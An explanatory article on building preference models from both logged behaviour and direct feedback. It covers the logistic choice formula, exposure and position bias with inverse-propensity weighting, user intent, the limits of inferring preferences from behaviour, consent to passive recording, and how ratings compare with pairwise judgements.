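# Combining observed behaviour and direct feedback to model individual preferences

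## What choices and answers each say about a preference

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts how much a person values each of the options open to them. Companies build these models into streaming services, shops, AI assistants and robots, and transport planners used them decades earlier to forecast who would take the train. A preference model can use data on behaviour, meaning what the person picked, skipped, bought or abandoned, and direct feedback, meaning what they say when asked. The main reason for combining the two sources is that they have different errors.

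A viewer on a video service might play short comedy clips most evenings and a documentary now and then, but say when asked afterwards that the documentaries were a better use of her time. If the service follows her plays, it will offer more comedy; if it follows her answer, it will offer documentaries, which she may leave unplayed. Her plays might reflect having only ten spare minutes before bed, or a home screen that puts the clips at the top. Her answer might reflect what she thinks a sensible person ought to enjoy. Both could also be accurate, if she prefers clips when she is tired and documentaries when she has a free evening. Counting more plays will not show which of these explanations is right.

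### Utility, choices and answers

A logged choice is a recorded selection, skip or other action, together with the options available at the time. The options matter because they limit what we can infer from the choice. If a viewer picked a comedy clip from a screen of only comedy clips, the log holds almost no information about how she feels about documentaries.

A follow-up question is one the service asks a person about an option they have just encountered or chosen. The person may be asked for a satisfaction rating, which scores one option on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, or for a pairwise judgement, which states which of two options they prefer. The viewer's remark is a loose pairwise judgement because it compares two genres rather than two videos. Economists call a preference inferred from actual choices a revealed preference, and one that people report a stated preference.

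Utility is the number that a preference model assigns to an option for a person, with higher numbers for options the person values more. Nobody observes this number, but a result that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954 justifies using it. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) starts from this result, which says that if a person's preferences are consistent, some utility function represents them. Consistent here means that the person never holds both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, and that if A is no better than C, and C is no better than B, then A is no better than B. Utility therefore summarises an ordering and need not measure pleasure or benefit. Analysts seldom see even the ordering. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's example, a web shop sees which of several items a customer clicks but never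 learns how she would rank the rest.

### The logistic choice formula

Real people do not pick the higher-utility option every time. Random utility models deal with this by supposing that a person acts on utility plus a random disturbance, which stands for whatever the analyst cannot see, such as mood or a distracting phone call. Suppose that the disturbances for different options are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two of them then follows the logistic distribution, and the chance of choosing A over B comes out as

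P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

where U(A) and U(B) are the two utilities and β is the choice scale, which describes how closely a choice or an answer follows utility. With β = 1 and a utility difference of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives about 73%. With no difference the formula gives 50%, and with a difference of 2 it gives 88%. If the difference stays at 1 and β rises to 3, the better option wins 95% of the time. If β falls to 0.2 it wins only 55% of the time, and the signal is mostly noise.

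The formula extends to longer menus. Each option gets the weight exp(β × U), and its chance of being chosen is its share of the total weight. The odds between any two options therefore stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Stanford's *Glossary*, part of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, lists this property as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It can lead to wrong predictions when two options are nearly identical. Suppose that a comedy clip and a documentary are equally attractive, and the service adds a second clip almost identical to the first. The formula now gives each video a one-third chance, so the chance of choosing comedy rises from a half to two thirds, whereas a viewer who first decides between the genres would still choose comedy about half the time.

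The utilities also have no fixed zero or unit. Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, because only differences enter the formula. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the pairwise version of the formula, describes the usual remedy, a convention such as making all the utilities sum to zero. Doubling every utility and halving β also leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A utility of 2 is therefore not "twice as good" as a utility of 1, and comparing one viewer's 2 with another's requires further assumptions.

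The formula that models a play can also model an answer. Milli's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, models many kinds of human input as implicit choices that a person makes in light of a single objective. On that view, the viewer who answers "the documentaries" is choosing between two possible statements. Choices and answers then share one set of utilities and differ in their β, which makes it possible to fit both together.

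Suppose the viewer had a clip and a documentary side by side ten times and played the clip eight times. With β = 1, the utility difference that yields 80% is about 1.4 in favour of comedy. The same utilities and β give her a 20% chance of judging the documentary better, so one such answer could be a slip, but five separate answers that all favour documentaries would have a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Noisier answers don't explain this much better, since even with β = 0, when answers are coin flips, five in a row have a probability of 1 in 32. More noise moves her chance of favouring documentaries towards 50% but never above it. If her answers keep favouring documentaries, then either her plays or her answers must depend on something besides this one utility, such as an impulse.

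The choice formula is an assumption about people, and it can be a bad one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn that a poor description of how humans generate preferences risks a poor approximation of what they value. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements. "Preference model" in the title means the assumed rule by which people produce judgements, like the choice formula here, and not the model of one person's utilities.) They ran human studies to test whether a designer can influence people to express preferences that agree more closely with the assumed rule. The attempt suggests that people do not already follow that rule.

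### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration", used alone, means correcting a preference model with the person's own judgements. For example, the model might learn from the viewer's plays that she values comedy most, and the service might then calibrate it by using her answers to raise the utility of documentaries.

Probability calibration means that a model's predicted probabilities match how often events happen, so events it predicts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Stanford calls this simply "calibration" and gives the example of an option that should win about 70% of its comparisons when the model predicts 0.7.

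A model can accurately predict how often a viewer will choose something without capturing whether she likes it, and vice versa. If it gives an 80% probability that she will play comedy, and she does so on eight evenings in ten, its probabilities match her behaviour about as well as they could, but they don't show whether she was glad of those evenings. Conversely, her answers may move the model's utilities in the right direction and still leave its predictions far too confident.

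### Where each source is strong and weak

| | Logged choices | Answers to follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Plentiful; ordinary use produces them | Scarce; many people do not reply |
| Cost to the person | None beyond using the service | Time, attention and interruption |
| Stakes | The person spends real time or money | Usually nothing follows from the answer |
| Link to the preference | Indirect, and ambiguous as to motive | Direct; the question can name what matters |
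| Options covered | Only those on offer at the time | Also options that do not yet exist |
| Typical error | Mistaking circumstance or habit for taste | Misreporting, by accident or to look good |

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls the ambiguity of choices the inversion problem. The probability of a behaviour given a person's mental state and context is not the same as its probability given the mental state alone. For example, a detailed peer review might come from real expertise, but how much a reviewer writes also depends on free time, fatigue and command of the language. Inferring expertise from the review therefore requires knowing the context or guessing it. The same is true of the viewer's choice, where the context is the late hour and the layout of the screen.

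Answers avoid that backward step, but they take effort to give, and people misreport. *Modeling User Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2014), which sets out a framework for comparing the two kinds of feedback, lists cognitive effort as one of the differences between them. The best-known case of misreporting concerns BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *Estimating Demand*, a textbook chapter, 15% of survey respondents said they would use it, while a model by the economist Daniel McFadden correctly put the figure at 6%.

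Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) measured it more recently in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, using a long-running American survey of older people. In 2016, some respondents under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good or poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and work. Their stated answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people did were smaller, though they were higher for people in their fifties than for those close to retirement. Méango and colleagues also cite several studies by other economists that found better agreement, in which careful questions predicted actual choices or gave similar estimates of preference.

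The evidence from economics applies less to a follow-up question than it might seem. The rail passengers and the older workers were predicting what they would do in circumstances they had not met, whereas the viewer is reporting on evenings she has already had. She may misremember them or want to sound serious, but she does not have to imagine anything. The evidence therefore bears more on "would you choose this?" than on "was this worth your time?" It also relies on comparing answers with later behaviour, which is the right test for a rail forecast but a questionable one when the behaviour itself is in doubt.

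### Origins

The formula combines older ideas. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a noisy-comparison model with Gaussian disturbances in 1927, the economist Paul Samuelson set out revealed preference theory in 1938, and Duncan Luce's work of 1959 supplied the logistic form. Transport planners then put the formula to use. According to a first-hand account in Access Magazine, the dominant planning tool in 1970 was the gravity model, which divided a city into zones and worked with the total flows of trips between them. The account describes the model as too coarse to predict how travellers would choose between modes of transport, and uncomfortable for anyone trained in economics because it left out individual behaviour. Discrete-choice models, which start from one person facing a short list of options, replaced it.

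Most economists went on to rely on revealed preference alone, rejecting stated answers because of hypothetical bias. Transport researchers still needed stated answers because they had to forecast demand for services that did not exist yet. Takayuki Morikawa wrote his 1989 MIT thesis on bringing stated preferences into travel demand models. Two years later, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada presented a full application in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. A rail operator ran 26 trains a day on an intercity route, and the four with high-grade cars were always full. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch if it upgraded more trains, which could not be determined from travel records.

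Morikawa and colleagues list four weaknesses of choice data. The data contain no information about services that do not exist, it is often unclear which options the person was considering, some attributes are measured with error, and others are so closely correlated that researchers cannot separate their effects. Time and cost are the standard example of such correlation, since a longer trip usually costs more. A survey can avoid this problem by describing trips in which the two vary independently.

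Their two sources also gave different estimates of the value of time. Actual trips implied that business travellers valued an hour of travel time at about 1,500 yen, while survey answers implied about 400 yen. Comparing these values is fairer than comparing raw utilities, because the value of time is the effect of an hour divided by the effect of a yen, so the choice scale cancels out. The evidence is still weak, because neither estimate of the effect of travel time reached conventional statistical significance, and the survey model used only the answers of bus and car passengers, while the model of actual trips included people who had taken the train. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, later extended the approach to people's subjective ratings of a service.

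Méango and colleagues have since dropped the requirement that answers resemble actions. They imagine job-seekers who state how likely they would be to accept various offers. One reports 90% for every offer, while another reports 90% when the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may exaggerate their willingness to work, which would make their answers poor forecasts, but the answers still distinguish a person who cares about wages from one who does not.

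Early recommender systems ran on explicit ratings, and the field later shifted to clicks, plays and purchases. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argued that this shift had gone too far and that recommenders should use what users say as well as what they do. They concede that behavioural data are far easier to get and very good at predicting further behaviour, and they quote Xavier Amatriain's view, based on his experience at Netflix, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". They focus on the remaining cases. One example, from a 2014 keynote by Neil Hunt, is that Netflix's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a subscriber who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

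Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest that a person who says one thing and does another may not understand their own desires, or may be dissatisfied with their behaviour and want to change it. In the first case, a system should ignore the answer and follow the behaviour. In the second, recommendations that follow past behaviour will entrench it. Their position paper has no experiment of its own and offers no procedure for telling which case applies to a given person, and the viewer's log of comedy clips would look the same in both.

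## Recording choices so that they can be interpreted

A fuller record of each choice can rule out some explanations for the viewer's plays. If the service stores only "comedy clip, 22:40", an analyst can't check whether any documentaries were on the screen, or whether the clip was at the top of it. Those facts are hard to reconstruct later because the screen keeps changing. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023) report in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* that editors at Videoland, a Dutch video service, reordered the homepage rows every day, while Spotify personalised the order for each session.

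### The parts of a log entry

A usable entry describes the situation as well as the action:

| Part of the entry | Example | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | Six videos, two of them documentaries | Whether she passed over a documentary or never had one to choose |
| Order | Comedy clip first, documentaries fifth and sixth | Whether position could explain the play |
| Action | Played the clip, stopped after four of its five minutes | How far she went with it |
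| Time | Tuesday, 22:40 | Whether late evenings differ from free afternoons |
| Context | Phone, homepage, autoplay off | Whether she started the clip herself |
| Chance of being shown | 50% for the clip, 10% for each documentary | How much to correct for unequal exposure |

"Shown" should mean the option reached her screen. If the documentaries appear only after scrolling, the entry has to include how far she scrolled.

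The logistic choice formula shows how much the interpretation of a choice depends on the list of options. Suppose the screen shows ten videos, each a comedy or a documentary, and the viewer plays a comedy. She may be indifferent between the genres, or she may value every comedy 1 unit of utility above every documentary, with β = 1. If nine of the ten videos are comedies, the chance that she plays a comedy is 90% if she is indifferent and 96% if she prefers comedy, so the play is only weak evidence that she prefers comedy. If only one is a comedy, the chances are 10% and 23%, so the play is more than twice as probable if she prefers comedy.

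*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from their feedback, but is wrong about which options the person had. Some mismatches can be very harmful, while under certain conditions the expected loss is zero. The paper mostly used randomly drawn sets of options, so its results don't show which mismatches are common in real logs. It also suggests that the robot could notice implausible combinations of options and feedback, and check the options with the person.

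### Why an unplayed option is not a rejection

Hu, Koren and Volinsky gave the classic account of this problem in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). They were building a recommender for television shows and could not ask viewers for ratings. Someone who did not watch a show might dislike it, not know about it, or have been out that evening. Ratings include dislikes, but viewing records contain only what people watched, so a model fitted to those records alone would learn only from positive examples.

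Hu and colleagues split each observation into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the person has watched any of the show and 0 if not. The confidence is 1 + α × r, where r counts full viewings and α is a constant, which they set to 40. A show watched once, 70% of the way through, gets a confidence of 29, a show watched twice gets 81, and a show never watched gets 1. The model then fits all the preferences, including the zeros, and gives more weight to errors on high-confidence observations. Unwatched shows therefore count as weak evidence of dislike. The split also separates how often someone watches a show from whether they like it. Hu and colleagues point out that a person may watch her favourite film only once but watch a series she merely likes every week.

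This method gives every unwatched show the same low-confidence score of zero. A service that logs the options shown can do better. If a documentary appeared on the viewer's screen on ten evenings and the viewer never played it, that is some evidence against it, whereas not playing a documentary that never appeared is no evidence at all. Even when the options are logged, the evidence is only relative, because playing a video usually replaces the screen, and a viewer who would have enjoyed two of the videos is recorded as choosing one.

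Position also distorts choices, because people tend to click what is near the top. A service can measure this effect by shuffling the order on a small share of screens. Suppose that on the shuffled screens people play the video in first place 12% of the time and the video in fifth place 4% of the time. Because the order was random, the threefold difference must come from position. A play from fifth place is therefore stronger evidence of preference than a play from first place.

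Some actions mislead even when the record of what was on screen is complete. Hu and colleagues mention gifts, purchases that disappointed the buyer, viewers who stay on a channel after the previous show ends, and viewers who have fallen asleep. To help interpret such actions, a shop can record that the customer asked for gift wrapping, and a video service can record that autoplay started the next episode. Viewing time is harder to interpret. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, observe that spending a long time on an item may mean interest, trouble understanding it, or distraction by something else. Asking the person could distinguish these explanations, whereas measuring the time more exactly would not.

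### Weighting for unequal exposure

Services show people options they are expected to like, so the log over-represents some options. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that it would enter the log. If the service showed a video with probability 0.1, a play of that video counts ten times. Methods based on this idea are widely used in recommender research, according to *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024).

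Suppose a catalogue holds 100 comedies and 100 documentaries, and the service shows the viewer one title at a time, never repeating any. She would play 40 of the comedies and 60 of the documentaries if she saw them all. The service shows each comedy with probability 0.5 and each documentary with probability 0.1. On average she sees 50 comedies and plays 20, and sees 10 documentaries and plays 6. The raw log suggests that she favours comedy by more than three to one. The weighted counts are

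comedies: 20 / 0.5 = 40

documentaries: 6 / 0.1 = 60

which are the right numbers. With only two groups, dividing plays by showings would lead to the same conclusion. Weights become useful when every title has its own probability and one model has to learn from all of them together.

The correction makes the estimate less stable. If the viewer plays one more documentary by accident, the estimate for documentaries rises from 60 to 70, whereas an extra comedy adds only 2 to the estimate for comedies. If the service had shown documentaries with probability 0.01, one accidental play would add 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the size of the catalogue often makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias.

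Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Recommendations as Treatments* how badly an uncorrected log can mislead. They took film ratings from 944 people and used a model to fill in the missing ones, which gave them a complete "true" set. They then hid about 95% of the ratings, hiding low ones more often, as happens when people mostly rate films they like. They compared two flawed sets of predictions. One wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Averaging over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the true errors.

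Schnabel and colleagues also tested the method on real data that included ratings of randomly chosen items, which give a fair standard of comparison. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 on Yahoo song ratings, and from 1.20 to 1.09 in a simulated coat shop, where 290 online workers each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. For the Yahoo data, the researchers estimated the propensities partly from 5% of the ratings people were asked to give to random songs, so a small number of well-chosen questions can make a large log more useful.

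Weighting fails for options that were never shown. If a documentary has no chance of appearing, the log contains no play to weight, and the formula would divide by zero. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every person has some chance of producing an observation for every item. A model can still extrapolate from similar titles or similar people, but weighting can't check those predictions. The service can instead show a few titles at random with a known probability, which will make some screens worse, or it can ask the viewer about titles she hasn't seen.

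Wrong propensities are a less obvious danger. Schnabel and colleagues found in simulations that even poor estimates of the propensities did no worse than making no correction. But in those simulations the chance of seeing a rating depended only on the rating itself, as their estimator assumed. Real exposure has other causes, such as a friend's recommendation. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that the method is reliable only when the propensities are properly specified. It describes some progress in specifying them for simple cases such as position bias, and calls exposure bias an open problem.

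It is hard to work out from purchase records which options a customer saw. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, used sales from an online wine retailer and assumed that a customer preferred each category she had bought to each one she had not. Because she may never have considered the categories she didn't buy, they weighted each comparison by the estimated chance of observing it. The corrected model recommended wines better than a benchmark based on popularity, especially wines that were new to the customer. But a pair of categories enters their data only when the customer bought exactly one of the two, so a category may seem widely seen partly because people like it. A record of the pages each customer saw would have helped distinguish how widely a category was seen from how much people liked it.

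### How intent changes the meaning of an action

Even with perfect weighting, the service can only estimate what the viewer would do if it showed her everything. The meaning of her actions depends on what she came to do. Someone who watches three trailers and leaves may have found nothing she liked, or she may have been choosing a film for the family to watch later. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) explains that in music streaming, scrolling is a bad sign when a person wants to hear something immediately but can be a good one when she wants to browse.

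Their post summarises a study at Spotify by Mehrotra, Lalmas and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Leveraging Intent and Interaction Signals to Predict User Satisfaction*. The researchers interviewed 12 users to find out why people open the app. They then sent an in-app survey to a sample of three million users, asking how satisfied they were with the home screen and why they were using it that day. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that six possible reasons came from the interviews and others from the in-app survey. The final list had eight, including reaching saved music quickly, finding background music and exploring an artist in depth. More than 100,000 people replied, and the researchers linked their answers to logged behaviour such as scrolling, time spent and songs saved.

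Mehrotra and colleagues compared three ways of predicting satisfaction. A single model for all sessions, with the stated intent as one more input, did little better than guessing. Such a model can raise or lower its prediction for each intent, but a scroll affects the prediction in the same way for all of them. A separate model for each intent did much better. The third approach was a multilevel model, which allows for differences between intents but uses data from all of them to improve predictions for those with little data. It improved accuracy by more than 20% over the single model, and beat the separate models by 4 to 14% for all but one intent. The useful signals also differed between intents. Time spent was informative when people wanted their saved music quickly, but not when they wanted something in the background.

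The result comes from one company, Spotify, and only about 4.5% of those surveyed responded, which needs its own correction. Bénédict and colleagues repeated the study at Videoland and found a weaker effect. Their model predicted whether people were satisfied, meaning a score of 4 or 5, with 81% accuracy whether or not it had data on their intent. It reached that accuracy by labelling practically everyone satisfied, as about 81% of them were. Including intent did help to identify the most dissatisfied users. The timing of the survey may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Spotify surveyed people when they returned to the home screen, while Videoland surveyed them after seven seconds on the homepage, when many had not yet watched anything.

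Recording intent brings its own difficulties. Spotify let people give only one reason, but Videoland users could give several and chose about two on average. Asking about intent may also change behaviour. Videoland users who reached the question bookmarked three times as many videos per session as users in general. People who already used bookmarks may have been keener to reply, but some may have discovered the feature from the survey.

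### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even if the service had a perfect log and could predict everything the viewer would ever do, it could not deduce what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions. The same log could come from a viewer who likes comedy and chooses well, one who likes documentaries and reliably chooses the opposite of what she likes, or one who wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine.

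Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second one, absurd as it sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both takes hardly any extra code, so "likes comedy, chooses well" and "dislikes comedy, chooses badly" are about equally simple. The routine with no wants is simpler than any other explanation, or about as simple. They also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that any realistic account of a person is much more complex than these empty ones.

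The logistic choice formula has the same ambiguity. The viewer's 80% chance of playing comedy came from β = 1 and a utility difference of 1.4 in favour of comedy, but β = −1 and the same difference in favour of documentaries would also produce it. Practical models exclude the second reading by requiring β to be positive. This assumption is sensible, but the viewer's plays cannot establish it, however many are recorded.

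This matters very little if the model is only used to forecast plays, because all the explanations predict the same ones. If it is used to recommend what the viewer values, a positive β rules out the absurd explanation, but a more realistic danger remains because the formula treats her mistakes as random noise that averages out over many choices. When people repeat a mistake through habit or temptation, the model counts each repetition as further evidence of preference, so a longer log makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

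Experiments narrow the gap, but they also need an assumption. When shuffling the videos on a screen shows that putting a video first triples its plays, an analyst who calls the extra plays a distortion assumes that nobody values a video for its position. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements about what people want, which the log doesn't contain, normative assumptions. They see "no reason for despair", since a few minimal assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data, and people routinely agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally.

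The theorem also applies to answers to follow-up questions, because answering is another action. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can shift with trivial details such as the order of the questions. Answers still help if one accepts that a person asked directly will usually lean towards what she values, which is a weaker assumption than that every evening's play was a good choice.

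### Consent to passive recording

The log entry described here holds more about the viewer than a list of plays would, and she does nothing to supply it. Hu and colleagues note that once a user approves the collection of usage data, the system requires no further explicit feedback. That is a reason to explain the recording properly at the start. The viewer should know which actions the service records, and that it also draws conclusions from what she leaves alone, such as a title she scrolls past. She should also know how the service will use the record, how long it will keep it, and how she can refuse or delete it. Videoland used consent banners and let people limit tracking individually, in line with the GDPR, the European data protection law. If a banner mentions only "usage data", she would be unlikely to learn from it that scrolling might count as a sign of dissatisfaction.

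People also need a way to correct the record. Jannach and colleagues point out that "because you watched" a film is a less convincing explanation for a recommendation than "because you rated it five stars", since the viewer may not have liked the film. If she can reply to the explanation, saying that the film was a gift or that her son was watching, she can correct the entry.

A service does not have to keep everything it can observe. Jannach and colleagues note that it could in theory track every mouse movement. There is no reason to store those movements unless a model uses them. "Late evening" may be as useful as an exact time, and a video service seldom needs a location. The Videoland models used twelve totals per session, such as the number of searches and the seconds before the first play, so a service with the same aim could compute the totals and delete the individual clicks. Correcting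 for exposure, however, would also require the options shown and their probabilities. The service could delete those details after fitting the model, but it could not then refit the old choices if its exposure estimates proved wrong.

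## Choosing between ratings, pairwise judgements and other questions

Even a log of everything on a viewer's screen doesn't show whether she was glad she watched it, so the service has to ask her. It could ask her to rate a comedy clip from 1 to 5, to compare it with the documentary she watched last night, or to say how likely she is to come back for more like it. Her answers to these similar-sounding questions may support different recommendations.

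### Levels and orders

A satisfaction rating measures how much the viewer liked a video, whereas a pairwise judgement shows only which of two videos she preferred. If she scores every video she watches 1 or 2, the service learns that it has shown her nothing good. Pairwise judgements would not reveal this, because one of two bad videos is usually still better than the other.

Suppose Ana and Ben have watched the same comedy clip and documentary, and both say the documentary was better. Ana rates the documentary 5 and the clip 4, while Ben rates them 2 and 1. A preference model that learns only from pairwise comparisons can't detect this difference in level, however many comparisons they make. Utilities of 3.4 and 2 fit their comparisons just as well as −2 and −3.4, because the choice formula uses only the difference between the two utilities.

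The service can show Ana more documentaries and keep some clips on her screen, since she enjoys both. Ben disliked both videos, the documentary slightly less, so the service should offer him other genres and perhaps ask what was wrong with these two. Until it finds something he likes, it has no good reason to start another documentary for him automatically.

However, Ben may be a strict marker whose 2 means the same as Ana's 4. The usual correction subtracts each person's average rating from their scores, which gives both Ana and Ben +0.5 and −0.5. This removes the difference in how they use the scale, but it also removes the level, which was the reason for asking for ratings.

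More ratings sometimes help. If Ben has given other videos 4 or 5, his 2 means he disliked this one. If he has never gone above 2, he may be strict or he may have disliked everything. We can help to separate these explanations by asking a pairwise question with an outside option, such as whether he would rather have watched the documentary or spent the half hour on something else. If Ana picks the documentary and Ben picks something else, their ratings probably reflect a real difference in how much they liked it. The outside option adds a reference point that comparisons between videos lack.

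### How people use a rating scale

Scores also bunch together near the top of the scale. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated an AI model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got the full 7. A viewer who has given a good documentary 5 out of 5 can't score an excellent one higher, but a pairwise judgement would still show which she prefers.

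A person's standards can drift too. After a month of excellent documentaries, the viewer may start giving 3 to the kind she used to give 4. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, looked for drift within a session. They kept the data of 94 people, each of whom either read or listened to 20 pairs of AI answers and rated every answer from 1 to 100. The ratings stayed level throughout, even though people worked faster as they went on. This suggests that fatigue didn't shift the ratings, but text sessions lasted only about half an hour, so the study can't rule out drift over months. A service could check for slower drift by asking the viewer to rate an old video again and compare it with a recent one. If both scores have fallen but she still ranks the two in the same order, her standards are more likely to have changed than her taste.

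### What a comparison costs

Pairwise judgements don't require people to use a rating scale, and people often find them easier. How much time they save depends on the task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described pictures, with ten questions in each format. A rating took 10.2 seconds on average and a comparison about 9.5, which is not a significant difference. Reading took up much of the time, and a comparison involves reading two captions. Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10, and suggest that comparisons save more time when the judgement needs more thought.

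For films, most of the effort is in watching. The viewer can rate a documentary as soon as it ends, but she can compare it only with something she has also seen and still remembers. The two options also have to be comparable. If she is asked "Was the five-minute clip better than the two-hour documentary?", she may not know whether the question means better before bed or better for a free Sunday, and her answer will then depend partly on which meaning she chooses.

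The number of answers needed also grows faster with comparisons than with ratings. Ten ratings of ten videos imply an order for all 45 possible pairs, apart from ties, while comparing every pair takes 45 answers. Choosing pairs well reduces that number, but even if the person answering never contradicts herself, no method can guarantee a full order from fewer than 22 comparisons. This is because ten videos have 3,628,800 possible orders, and no answer is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain.

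Broukhim and colleagues also found that people rated whichever answer came second slightly higher, in both text and audio. A service can cancel this bias on average by randomising which option comes first, and it should record the order it used.

### How much better

A pairwise judgement doesn't show how much better the preferred option is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two AI models tested on three requests. Model B is better on two of them by 0.2 units each, and model A is better on the third by 100 units because it avoids a dangerous medical error. Counting wins favours B, although A is better by 99.6 units overall. They prove that no training method that uses only the winners can always pick out the best model.

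The logistic choice formula doesn't fully solve this, because it infers the size of a utility difference from how consistently people choose. Almost everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and almost everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Since people agree almost 100% of the time in both cases, the formula makes the two differences look equally large.

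Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask how much a person would pay to swap the worse answer for the better one. Five people supplied more than 25,000 such amounts, and reported that naming an amount made each judgement roughly 6 to 10% slower. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts in held-out judgements with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer won, so the amounts are consistent enough to learn from. But nobody actually paid, so the amounts are open to the same hypothetical bias as the rail survey. A simpler option is to let people say "slightly better" or "much better", which takes almost no extra effort but gives only a rough measure of how strong the preference is.

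### Disagreement between the formats

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same conclusions. They collected ratings of single AI answers and separate judgements comparing pairs of them, with "equal" allowed. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The results from the two formats differed in about 59% of 500 human comparisons.

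That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of the comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, as one would expect when two answers of similar quality both get a 5. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Bansal and colleagues also found that the answers were closer in quality in inconsistent cases than in consistent ones.

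The researchers collected the two formats independently, so the study can't show how often one person would contradict herself by switching format. Some of the remaining conflict may instead come from differences between people. In a separate check that used only pairwise judgements, one person's verdict matched the verdict of three others just 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal".

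More recent experiments have asked the same people for both ratings and pairwise comparisons. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The paintings were divided into three categories of 50, and five experts judged each category, rating every painting from 1 to 5 and also comparing paintings in pairs. The researchers ranked the paintings separately from each expert's ratings and comparisons, then measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons (0.795) than for ratings (0.697). When the researchers split the experts into two groups, the rankings from comparisons were also more consistent between the groups.

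The comparisons took far more work, as each expert gave 3,060 pairwise judgements but only 250 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. The coarse scale may still explain part of that advantage, because anyone who rates 50 paintings on a five-point scale has to give at least ten of them the same score.

Minni and colleagues found a similar advantage for comparisons. Two people agreed on the winner 85% of the time when it was worked out from their ratings. When they compared the options directly, they agreed 95% of the time for different pictures and 90% for captions of the same picture. But the comparisons between different pictures were mostly easy, with the two options an average of 2.6 points apart on a five-point scale. Easy pairs make comparisons look more reliable than they would be for two documentaries the viewer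 liked about equally.

Broukhim and colleagues asked people to rate two answers and then choose a winner or declare a tie. When people chose a winner, their ratings differed by an average of 42 points if they had read the answers and 28 if they had listened to them. When they declared a tie, the gap was 3 or 4 points in both groups. The choices and ratings therefore largely agreed, although people may have made their choices match the scores they had just given. A rule that requires a gap of 30 points for a clear preference would still miss many of the listeners' preferences.

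The choice of format can also decide which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on an AI's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved on the starting system by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model improved on it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5. If a service trains and tests on the same format, its model may therefore score well by fitting the format rather than the person.

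### Whether people repeat their answers

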